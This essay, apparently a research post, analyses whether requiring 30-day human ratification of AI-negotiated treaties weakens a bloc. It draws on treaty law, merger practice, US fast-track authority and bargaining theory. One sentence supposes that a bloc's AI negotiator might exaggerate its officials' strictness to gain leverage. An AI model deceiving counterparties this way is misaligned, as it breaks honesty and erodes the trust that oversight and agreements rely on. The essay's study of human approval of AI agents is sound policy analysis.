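Nobody publishes the odds that one bloc will gain a decisive strategic advantage over another. The closest public measure is how far the followers in AI trail the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with proprietary ones, which customers can use but not download. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and looks back to when a publicly available proprietary model first matched it.

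On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

A 30-day approval window is about a third of Kimi's lag. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November, and its lag then grew by a day every day because its score didn't change. A bloc that stopped all its work for 30 days would likewise fall 30 days further behind, but a bloc that only withheld its signature while its researchers carried on needn't fall behind at all.

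Followers have stayed within about six months of the leaders for more than two years, which suggests that positions don't usually shift much in a month. But Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps could be longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, which allows for a much bigger gap than Kimi's. A lag in days can also understate the gap when progress speeds up. If the leaders start moving twice as fast, they will advance as far in 93 days as they did in 186 before.

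Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its work. According to the news site Decrypt, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it.

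Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. By the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). However, Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

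Both statements could be true. AI might do a large share of the work without raising the overall pace, if a lack of computing power is holding the researchers back. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. The October statement refers to a measured trend, so it is better evidence of the pace up to that point, but not of the pace in 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that pace to be much higher. Their forecast for the AI Futures Project relies heavily on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. They think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless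 developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

At double the old pace, a 30-day approval window contains 60 days' worth of progress. If all the rivals speed up together, their relative positions needn't change. If only the leader doubled its pace, the gap would widen by 30 days' worth of ordinary progress in every window, which would be uncomfortable but far from decisive. In *AI 2027*, the gap between the rivals grows by about 15 months' worth in the same time.

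Lifland and colleagues may well be wrong about the dates. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they call their explanation of why their earlier model failed highly preliminary. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. But if specialists can misjudge the pace so badly within three months, a ratifying bloc that chooses a 30-day window because positions shift slowly today may have to shorten it sooner than it expects.

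### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic, a leading competitor, recently chose to delay pretraining its next model, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

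In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants to slow AI development, but calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, but criticises Anthropic for racing to superintelligence in the first place.

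The delay may have set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project in which the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything at all, since it might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

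Anthropic has also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The same modelling suggests that this would matter more, although it sounds like a smaller sacrifice. If the company kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The effect is larger because each wait delays the use of a model that would speed up the next round of research.

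Approval windows probably work similarly. A bloc can take 30 days to ratify a single treaty and lose little if its laboratories and factories keep working. But if every agreement must wait 30 days, and each supplies the chips or data the bloc needs for its next project, the delays add up even though none looks serious alone.

We can learn little from Anthropic's decision about what happens when somebody else is waiting for an answer. The company was delaying its own project and could choose when to do so. It is also one of the leaders, so it could give up some of its lead, which a bloc that is already behind cannot do. No other party had made Anthropic an offer that might lapse in December, and none could use the six weeks to sign with a rival instead.

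## The view that human approval can be written into the agreement

If two AIs can negotiate a treaty in an hour, they can use part of that hour to agree on what each side may do while humans review it. On this view, waiting for approval is dangerous mainly when there are no rules for the waiting period. States, companies and the US Congress have all had to make such rules, because human negotiators also reach terms long before the people they represent approve them.

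### From envoys to parliaments

An envoy several weeks' travel from home couldn't send every draft back for the ruler to read, so rulers issued "full powers", a document that named the envoy as their representative. According to the 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, a ruler who ratified a treaty in those days was only confirming that the envoy had really held these powers. If the powers were in order, the ruler was obliged to ratify. An AI with full authority would be in much the same position.

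This changed during the nineteenth century, as governments began to use ratification to put treaties before their parliaments. Approval now applied to the treaty itself, so a state could read the text and refuse it. Then, as states began to do much more business with each other, especially on economic and technical matters, they turned to exchanges of notes and other informal agreements that usually bind them on signature. By 1966 they were concluding a very large proportion of their treaties without ratification.

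In this second shift, states stopped requiring approval for many agreements as the number grew. People who expect competition to end human approval could cite this, but states dropped the requirement mostly for less formal agreements and kept the right to ask for approval whenever they wanted it.

Governments couldn't agree on whether a treaty needs ratification when its text doesn't mention it, so the International Law Commission gave up on a default rule. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) leaves the matter to the states. They can require ratification in the treaty or agree on it in some other way. A single state can also reserve the right to ratify, by signing "subject to ratification" or by making its intention clear during the talks. The Commission thought this was fair to the other states because they always either agree to the condition or get notice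 of it.

The ratifying bloc could therefore keep its 30-day period without anyone's permission. It would only have to announce the period, and the fast bloc could then decide whether to sign on those terms.

Approval can also take simpler forms. States introduced "signature subject to acceptance" mainly to let governments re-examine treaties that didn't have to go through their full constitutional procedures. A bloc could similarly give one minister three days to review a minor fishing agreement and keep the 30-day review for any agreement that would be hard to undo.

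### Rules for the time between signing and approval

Thirty days is very short by treaty standards. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea entered into force 12 years after states adopted it in 1982. The treaty banning nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, still hadn't entered into force when Rydberg wrote.

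Article 18 of the Vienna Convention covers such gaps automatically. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it won't join. A state that has consented to the treaty has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, as long as its entry isn't unduly delayed. So both of our blocs would have this duty from the moment of signing.

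In 1935, a group of Harvard lawyers gave the example of a state that signs a treaty promising not to fortify a place on its frontier, then builds the fortifications before anyone has ratified it.

Few real breaches are that blatant. Rydberg points out that the Convention never defines "defeat", that the threshold is high, and that a state doesn't have to comply with the treaty's provisions in the meantime. No court or tribunal has found a violation of Article 18. If the fast bloc launched 50 trawlers while the other bloc's officials were reading the fishing treaty, it would be behaving badly, but it could argue, probably successfully, that the quotas still had a purpose.

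Article 25 provides a much stronger option, provisional application, under which states agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force. According to Rydberg, the provisions they apply this way bind them in the ordinary way, and a state that breaks them is normally responsible under international law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it doesn't intend to join the treaty.

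The two blocs could use this to freeze their fleets and admit inspectors on day one, and leave the long-term quotas until day 30. The fast bloc couldn't use the wait to build trawlers, and the other bloc's officials could still refuse the treaty.

Provisional application can weaken human approval, though, because officials end up voting on an agreement that is already being applied. In 2010 the European Union and the United States began to apply an agreement on sharing bank data before the European Parliament had voted on it. Parliament asked for a two-week suspension. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said this was impossible because the parties had signed the agreement and so were obliged not to defeat its purpose. Rydberg doubts this reasoning because it would mean no state could ever stop applying a treaty provisionally. Parliament rejected the agreement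 that February.

Temporary arrangements can last for years. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in December 1994, applied it provisionally until October 2009 and never joined. Blocs that want humans to make a real decision would do better to have the interim terms lapse on day 30 unless the officials approve.

This works only if the AI can commit its bloc to something immediately. If the whole text has to wait for ratification, so does the fleet freeze, which makes the freeze useless. Treaty law contains a small exception for this reason. Under Article 24 of the United Nations convention, clauses about how states give their consent, and about other matters that necessarily arise before a treaty enters into force, apply as soon as the states adopt the text.

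The ratifying bloc needs a similar exception, such as a narrow mandate. Before the talks, its leaders could authorize the AI to freeze the fleet for up to 30 days, or to put down a deposit of a certain size, without asking anyone. The leaders would give up some control, but far less than if they gave the AI full authority.

### Break-up fees in company mergers

Companies that merge face the same gap. After the two boards sign a contract, usually the shareholders of at least one company must still vote on the deal and competition authorities must review it. In the United States, the parties to a large merger must generally wait 30 days after notifying the authorities, who can extend the wait by asking for more information.

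The contract usually requires the company being bought to run its business normally during this time, which works like Article 18 except that courts enforce it. It also usually bars that company from seeking other buyers. A clause like this, if the fast bloc could be persuaded to accept it, would directly address the worry that the bloc will spend the 30 days signing with everyone else.

Merger contracts also set fees for leaving the deal. A company that drops its buyer for a better offer typically pays the buyer a termination fee of a few per cent of the purchase price. Buyers sometimes promise fees too. In September 2022 the software company Adobe agreed to buy Figma, which makes design software, for about $20 billion. After British and European regulators objected, the companies abandoned the deal in December 2023, and Adobe paid Figma $1 billion. The fee partly compensated Figma for the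 15 months it had spent waiting.

A termination fee doesn't always give a party the right to withdraw. Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July. The contract included a $1 billion termination fee, but he couldn't just pay it and leave. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he did so in October. A bloc that relies on its officials' power to reject a deal should make sure that its AI has kept that power in the text.

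Deposits can also help with third parities, such as the small state in the earlier example that will sell priority passage through its strait to only one bloc. Suppose the ratifying bloc offers 100 and the fast bloc offers 90 today, and the seller could get only 70 if it waited a month and the officials then refused. If the seller thinks approval is 80% likely, the ratifying bloc's offer is worth 94 to it and still wins. If it thinks approval is only 50% likely, that offer is worth 85, but the ratifying bloc can still win by adding a non-refundable deposit of slightly more than 5. A bloc with slow approval can therefore still win such deals, but at a higher price, especially if its officials have a reputation for being unpredictable.

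### A mandate followed by a yes-or-no vote

The US Congress has tried several ways of controlling trade negotiators. A 1934 law let the president agree to tariff cuts with other countries and put them into effect without asking Congress again, according to Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi's *Fast Track Authority and International Trade Negotiations* (2007). The cuts had to stay within specified limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). In our terms, the president had a mandate but did not need ratification.

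This worked well enough for tariffs because Congress could set a numerical limit on them. But in the trade talks of 1963–1967, the president's negotiators also made commitments on customs valuation and on duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. Some members of Congress complained that the president had exceeded his authority. Future talks would mostly be about barriers other than tariffs, so Congress decided to keep the final say on those barriers.

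The result was the Trade Act of 1974, which created what is now called trade promotion authority. Congress sets objectives in advance, and the president has to consult it during the talks. Congress then votes on the finished agreement by a deadline, without amendments. Conconi and colleagues describe limits of 20 hours of debate in each house and 90 legislative days for the whole process.

Two blocs could copy this by giving each AI a mandate for anything its principal can express as a limit, such as a maximum catch. Officials would vote on the rest but couldn't rewrite it.

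Trade promotion authority appears to have a strong record. Congress approved 17 trade agreements between 1979 and 2024, 16 of them under this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). Congress eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted this way. The votes weren't a formality, since the House of Representatives passed the agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic by only 217 to 215.

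That record doesn't prove the procedure helped. Congress tended to grant the authority when a president wanted to make deals, so we would expect deals in those years anyway. Presidents could also withhold agreements that looked likely to fail. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed with 11 other countries in 2016, never came to a vote in Congress, even though the authority was in force.

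The advocacy group Public Citizen argues that trade agreements multiplied under every system, including in 1967–1975 and 1995–2002, when Congress delegated no authority. The United States signed its agreement with Jordan in the second period, but Jordan is a small economy, and its agreement was the only one of the 17 that didn't use the procedure.

The model by Conconi and colleagues predicts that fewer barriers will fall when Congress keeps the power to amend. They tested its predictions about how members vote on fast-track authority, but not whether deals fail without it. A Senate committee gave more direct evidence in 1974, when it reported that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate unless Congress promised to vote within a definite time, although the committee was arguing for the law. Fast track probably helped with large agreements, but nobody has measured how much.

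The partners who complained wanted a deadline and a text that Congress couldn't rewrite, but they were prepared to negotiate even though Congress could still reject the agreement.

Celik, Karabay and McLaren (2018), in *Fast-Track Authority*, suggest a reason why the ban on amendments matters. When a small country negotiates with the United States, its companies start spending money to prepare for the American market before the deal is final, perhaps by improving their goods, and they can't get that money back. The small country therefore needs the deal more by the time Congress votes than it did at the start, and Congress could demand terms better for the United States if it could amend the text. The small country might foresee this and never begin the talks. A promise not to amend can therefore leave both sides better off.

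The promise can be broken, because either house can change its rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia. Congress has also made presidents renegotiate parts of some agreements before it would consider them. Still, the deals survived some long waits. Among the free trade agreements that the Congressional Research Service lists, the time between signing the agreement and the president's signing the law to implement it was shortest for Israel, at 50 days. For Colombia it was almost five years.

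### When one side can wait and see

The main objection to one-sided ratification is that it gives the ratifying bloc a free option, meaning a right to accept or reject the deal later without giving anything in return. That bloc can approve the treaty if events go badly for it during the ratification window, or refuse and do something better if they go well, while the other bloc has no such choice.

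In an example with invented numbers, the treaty would give 50 each to A, the fast bloc, and B, the ratifying bloc. During the window, one bloc's outside option becomes 60 and the other's becomes 20, with each bloc equally likely to get the 60. Without a deal, each can expect an average of 40.

Suppose only B may refuse. When B's outside option falls to 20, its officials approve, and both blocs get 50. When it rises to 60, they refuse, which leaves B with 60 and A with 20. On average, B gets 55 and A gets 35. A does better with no deal, so A won't sign.

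Giving A the same right makes things worse. One of the blocs always has an outside option of 60, and that bloc always refuses.

| Who may refuse during the window | What A expects | What B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 |
| Only B, without paying | 35 | 55 |
| A and B, without paying | 40 | 40 |
| Only B, for a fee above 10 | 50 | 50 |
| No deal in the first place | 40 | 40 |

Lawyers noticed this sort of problem long ago. A representative can sign a treaty provisionally, and if the state later confirms the signature, it counts from the original date. Some governments wanted the option of choosing the later date instead. The International Law Commission rejected the idea because a state could then pick whichever date suited it after seeing what had happened in between.

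A withdrawal fee solves the problem in our example. If B has to pay A more than 10 to refuse, then even when B is lucky and has an outside option of 60, refusing leaves it with less than the 50 it would get from the treaty. B therefore approves whether or not it is lucky, and A can safely sign.

B's officials can still refuse if they find something bad enough. With a fee of 15, refusing leaves B with 45 if it has been lucky, so the officials should refuse if a hidden flaw makes the treaty worth less than that. But if B has been unlucky, refusing leaves it with only 5, and they would have to accept almost any flaw. The fee therefore protects A but weakens human control, and it removes most of that control when B is already in trouble.

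B could also accept worse terms in exchange for the option to refuse. Suppose the treaty gives A 65 and B 35, and B may refuse without penalty. A then gets 65 half the time and 20 half the time, an average of 42.5. B gets 35 or 60, an average of 47.5. Both averages are better than having no deal, so A would still sign with B. Compared with an equal treaty that binds at once, ratification leaves B worse off by 2.5 and A by 7.5.

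The AIs could renegotiate when one side wants to refuse. If B's outside option is 60 and A's is 20, a deal worth 100 still has a surplus of 20, and splitting it evenly would give B 70 and A 30. The AIs could write the new treaty within an hour, but B's officials would need another 30 days to read it, and the outside options might change again in that time. A might also have spent money preparing for the first treaty, as the small country's companies do in the account by Celik and colleagues. Parties that signed to avoid risk would again be gambling on whether they get 70 or 30.

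The window does harm only if outside options move by more than 10, the amount by which the treaty beats each bloc's original outside option. If they move by only 5 either way, each bloc ends up with an outside option of 35 or 45. Both are below the treaty's 50, so neither bloc wants to refuse. The harm also depends on the two outside options moving in opposite directions. If a recovery in fish stocks raised both to 60, the blocs would be right to drop the treaty.

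If the blocs in Forethought's race for 10,000 units signed an equal split when each had an even chance of winning, the leading bloc's officials would want to refuse approval only if their side's chance rose above 92.5% during the approval window.

If that did happen, a fee couldn't save the treaty. At 95%, the race is worth about 1,310 units more to the leader than its half of the split. The fee would have to exceed that, but each side owns only 10 units today. Forethought notes in its discussion of private deals that escrow, where a third party holds the money in advance, can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet. There would also be no court to make the winner pay afterwards.

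### Terms for deals between AIs

For the largest agreements, then, the blocs need something other than a fee. They could use the minimal early agreement that Christiano suggested for Alice and Bob, who would quickly promise to divide things later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to before they knew who was winning.

A promise like this changes what happens if the full treaty fails. In the example with A and B, suppose the AIs agree within the hour that each bloc will get 45 if anyone refuses the main text. Luck during the window no longer matters, because nobody can fall back on an outside option of 60. Officials would approve a treaty worth 50 and refuse one that turned out to be worth less than 45, as we want them to. The fee of 15 achieved this only when B was lucky. The drawback is that the minimal promise has to bind immediately, so the ratifying bloc must let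 its AI make it under a mandate.

Christiano also describes a stranger version that needs no early agreement. Alice wins, waits until technology is much better, and then simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she can't tell whether she has really won or is living in a simulation that Bob is running to decide how well to treat her. Both then have a reason to be generous, though it would be risky for a government to rely on this.

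Caps are much more practical. Forethought suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can commit through early deals, for example to 10% of what a person will eventually own, so that a foolish decision can't ruin them. The proposal is meant for individuals, but a bloc could similarly let its AI commit up to a tenth of the bloc's future resources on its own authority and require human approval for anything beyond that.

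Suppose each AI promises that if its side wins the race for 10,000 units, it will give the loser a fixed share. Even a tenth makes a large difference. The table uses Forethought's formula again, and its last column gives the chance of winning above which a side would rather race.

| Share the winner gives the loser | Worth to each side at even odds | Leader prefers the race above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | – |
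| 1% | 995 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 98.5% |
| 25% | 4,330 | 96.5% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 92.5% |

With a promise of 10%, each side gets almost 60% of the benefit of an equal split. The promise also stays attractive to a leader for longer than an equal split would, and a winner has less to gain by breaking it. So a ratifying bloc could let its AI sign a 10% promise on the first day and still give its officials 30 days to consider a further 40%. As with an equal split, the benefit is smaller if the parties mind risk less.

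Under Forethought's voiding clauses, the parties agree to cancel the deal if an AI model they chose together later finds that the deal was badly conceived, given what they could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but only in fairly extreme cases, and Forethought would allow much broader grounds.

In theory, such a clause avoids the free option, since a party can't use it just because its luck has changed. If B got lucky and had an outside option of 60, it would still have to stay in. But the judge has to tell an honest mistake from ordinary regret, which will be hard when the party asking for release has a lot to gain. The judge is also a model, so the clause doesn't amount to human approval unless the parties let a panel of people decide instead. And cancelling the treaty doesn't help if it has already led to something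 irreversible, such as a value handshake.

Blocs can limit that danger by agreeing in stages, much as the rival AIs in *AI 2027* hand over power to a jointly designed successor step by step. Forethought suggests a first deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate about the rest near the end of that time. This would suit leaders who don't fully trust or understand their AI's advice, because a mistake would affect only the first stage. Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a precedent. The treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

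However, Forethought warns that a fixed term can restart the race. If both blocs know the deal will soon expire, each may rush to get into the strongest position for the next round, and the deal might unravel before its term is up. Even if it lasts, whichever side is more powerful by then will get better terms, and the blocs will lose much of what they gained by agreeing early. When the deal expires after 20 years, both sides have a free right to refuse, as in the third row of the table for A and B, and their outside options may have changed enormously by then.

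The Antarctic Treaty avoided this because it had no expiry date. After 30 years, any of the main parties could call a conference to review it, but the old terms stayed in force during any review. Two blocs could copy that arrangement, so a side wanting new terms would have to persuade the other instead of waiting for the old ones to expire. The arrangement would still depend on each side being strong enough 20 years later to hold the other to the old terms.

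## The view that required approval strengthens a negotiator

A negotiator who needs approval can truthfully tell the other side that the people at home would reject a low offer. On this view, the ratifying bloc gets better offers because its officials might refuse a deal. The fast bloc's AI offers more to avoid a refusal than it would offer an AI that could sign without approval.

### Gaining by being unable to concede

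The classic argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. When many prices would suit both a buyer and a seller, each would rather give way than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so logic alone doesn't settle the price. Schelling thinks that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because one side can settle the price by giving up its own freedom to concede.

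Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe he won't pay more. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

A board of directors could get the same result by authorising an agent to pay $16,000 and then not meeting again for several months. Schelling thinks governments do something similar. Other countries may expect American negotiators to give way eventually, but not if the law fixes the American position and Congress clearly won't reconvene in time to change it.

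The board and Congress have given their negotiators mandates and are not available to relax the limits. A ratifying bloc's officials are available for the 30 days they have to consider the treaty. Schelling noticed that such availability can ruin the tactic, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the buyer would only have moved the haggling to someone else. The fast bloc could likewise take its case to the officials, who strengthen their AI only if they are harder to persuade than the AI would have been.

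The idea came to Schelling in graduate school. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he kept seeing it in practice during the five years he then spent working on the Marshall Plan and on foreign-aid and military negotiations. But *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresents how the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam went, because he relied too much on microeconomics and an American view of the Cold War. Those were confrontations backed by force, so the criticism has little bearing on treaties that a parliament has to approve.

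### What the officials would approve

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied Schelling's idea to ratification in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes international talks as a two-level game in which a leader bargains both with foreigners and with people at home. A leader's "win-set" is the set of agreements that people at home would approve in a yes-or-no vote. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. If they do, a negotiator with a small win-set has an advantage, because the other side can't push them as far.

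Suppose our two blocs are dividing 100 units. Each would get nothing without a deal, and they would normally take 50 each. The ratifying bloc's officials announce that they will refuse any treaty that gives their bloc less than 60, so any deal must now give it between 60 and 100. If the AIs split that range down the middle, the ratifying bloc gets 80 and the fast bloc gets 20.

The ratifying bloc gains that much from an announcement only if the AIs split the range evenly. An even split makes sense if the bloc could get 60 elsewhere, as the bicycle seller could fall back on a shop. But its officials have only ruled out some treaties, and the fast bloc's AI may offer the smallest share they will approve.

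Game theorists' standard model, in which the two sides take turns making offers, gives a more modest answer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that even a genuine outside option makes no difference in this model unless it is better than what a party would have got anyway. If it is better, the party gets only the value of that option. The table applies both rules to our blocs, assuming that they are equally patient and that the fast bloc would accept any share.

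| Smallest share the officials will approve | Ratifying bloc's share if the AIs split the remaining range | Ratifying bloc's share if they take turns making offers |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Under both rules, the officials seem to gain by demanding more, up to the most the fast bloc will offer. If the fast bloc won't go below 45, it can offer at most 55. Officials who insist on 60 would then get no treaty, though one would still be possible if they insisted on 50.

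Putnam's example of such a failure is the long dispute between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. The negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each one for domestic reasons. Putnam says war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets didn't overlap.

The officials' threat also has to be believable. When they vote, their only alternative to the treaty is no treaty. Putnam quotes a congresswoman who voted for the 1986 tax reform despite her worries about it, because the only alternative was no reform. The less people lose without an agreement, the smaller their win-set and the harder their negotiator can bargain.

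Requiring officials' approval gives a bloc very little leverage when it is already losing ground, which is when it most needs leverage. In Forethought's race for 10,000 units, a side with a 10% chance of winning values the race at about 2.5 units. Its officials would be foolish to refuse a treaty worth 1,000 units, and the fast bloc's AI can work that out as easily as they can.

Officials may refuse a deal for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs. In the talks over the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty needed the support of at least 67 senators. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further American concessions would seriously endanger ratification. These warnings were credible because anyone could count how many senators supported the treaty.

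Other constraints are easier to fake. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to stimulate the German economy but publicly seemed reluctant to the end. According to Putnam, he privately favoured the policy, and only his closest advisers suspected that he did. A ratifying bloc's AI might similarly exaggerate how strict its officials are. If other blocs expect this, they will discount even its honest warnings.

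Partners also have to worry that the negotiator can't keep its promises. Putnam calls such a failure involuntary defection, because the negotiator would keep the promise if the people at home allowed it. In 1985–87 the Germans feared that the Reagan administration, however sincere its promises, couldn't get a budget deficit cut through American politics. This fear was a major obstacle to economic coordination. Putnam thinks the separation of powers gives American negotiators more bargaining power but makes other countries warier of dealing with them. The strait-owning state showed this wariness when it preferred a smaller offer today, as did the fast bloc when it objected to giving its rival a free option.

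### Tests in European negotiations

Most of the systematic evidence comes from the European Union, where governments bargain constantly and some have much stricter parliaments than others. Every member state has to ratify a new EU treaty. Ministers vote on ordinary EU laws in the Council, often by a qualified majority, and national parliaments don't ratify the result.

Needing ratification at home seems to help governments in treaty talks. In 2002, the political scientists Simon Hug and Thomas König compared what governments wanted from the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam with what they got. Governments that faced domestic constraints in more areas of the treaty gained more. In *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (2004), König and Slapin extended this work to institutional and procedural questions, using opinion polls of each party's supporters to estimate what the parliaments would accept.

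König and Slapin then modeled the treaty talks as a series of two-player bargaining games. On substantive policy issues, Finland had the most domestic constraints of any government, and the model gave it 83% of the bargaining power against the European Parliament, which had no domestic constraints. Of the four pairings they tried on those issues, this one came closest to the actual treaty.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model partly assumes that constraints help a negotiator. König and Slapin treated a government with more constraints as more patient, and patient players always do better in this kind of game. The pairing also fitted well partly because the range of outcomes between the two players happened to lie near the final treaty. On institutional questions, Britain had no constraints, so the model predicts that it would accept its opponent's first offer in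 full, which König and Slapin admit is unlikely.

They also found that governments did best when parliament was sceptical but only moderately at odds with them, and that highly divided governments did poorly. Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff had earlier modelled a possible reason. As a legislature becomes harder to satisfy, the outcome first moves towards what the negotiator wants, then passes that point and ends up nearer to what the legislature wants. A bloc's leaders might therefore welcome officials who are slightly stricter than they are, but if the officials were much stricter, the AI could negotiate a treaty that the leaders dislike.

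Evidence from ordinary laws is less favourable. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, studied 66 legislative proposals that the Council discussed in 1999 and 2000. More than 150 experts placed each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100 for each of 162 disputed issues. Schneider and colleagues then tested how closely several bargaining models predicted the outcomes.

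The basic model used only what each party wanted, and its predictions were off by an average of 20.96 points. The next model gave extra weight to any government that had a powerful parliamentary committee on EU affairs with politics different from the government's. The average error rose to 22.85, though it should have fallen if such committees strengthened governments. A model that included how much each party cared about an issue did best, with an average error of 19.49.

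This counts against the idea that any domestic opposition helps, but it is a weak test of ratification, because a committee that can criticize a minister is a much weaker obstacle than a parliament that can reject a treaty. Ministers could also decide 111 of the 162 issues by qualified majority, so a government that refused to compromise might lose the vote. Adding domestic constraints reduced the error slightly, from 16.31 to 16.07, in 39 cases that required unanimity under one procedure, but increased it in 12 that required unanimity under another. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the constraints on different governments often cancel out, which would hide an advantage that one government might have against a single rival.

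Officials who have a veto may not use it, either. *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) starts from the observation that EU governments with a veto usually support the European Commission's proposals, even when they would have preferred to stay closer to existing policy. Outright rejections are rare. The Commission might be writing proposals that it knows will pass, in which case the veto affects the proposals without being used. But if the fast bloc saw a rival's officials repeatedly approve disappointing treaties, it would have little reason to improve its offers.

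The evidence on trade is thinner. König and Slapin point out that Milner and Rosendorff supported their model with only one case, the North American Free Trade Agreement, which nearly failed to win approval. The best-known American failure shows the harm that unpredictable approval can do. In the trade talks of the 1960s, the president's negotiators agreed to drop the "American Selling Price", a way of calculating some import duties from American prices, but Congress then refused to abolish it. Putnam traces the 1974 Trade Act's ban on amendments to this episode.

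### When officials must answer every offer

Slow officials can badly weaken a bloc if they have to approve each offer instead of just the final text. The alternating-offers model shows why. Side A proposes a division of 100 units, and side B either accepts or makes a counter-offer, which A can accept or counter in turn. Past offers don't bind anyone, and both sides would rather have their share sooner.

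The economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, this game has only one solution in which neither side relies on threats it wouldn't carry out. In that solution, the two sides agree immediately. If they can exchange offers very quickly, their shares depend only on their patience. According to Binmore and colleagues, A's share tends to ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rates at which A and B discount the future. A higher rate means less patience.

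We can adapt the same reasoning to sides that are equally patient but take different times to answer. Suppose A needs *a* days to reply to an offer and B needs *b* days. Let δ be what one unit received tomorrow is worth today, let *x* be the fraction A gets when A proposes, and let *y* be the fraction A gets when B proposes. Each side offers just enough to stop the other from refusing and making a counter-offer, so

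1 − *x* = δᵇ(1 − *y*) and *y* = δᵃ*x*.

Solving these gives *x* = (1 − δᵇ)/(1 − δᵃ⁺ᵇ). When the delays are too short for the surplus to lose much value, this is close to *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is B's response time divided by the sum of both response times. If A answers in one day and B in nine, A gets about nine tenths of the surplus.

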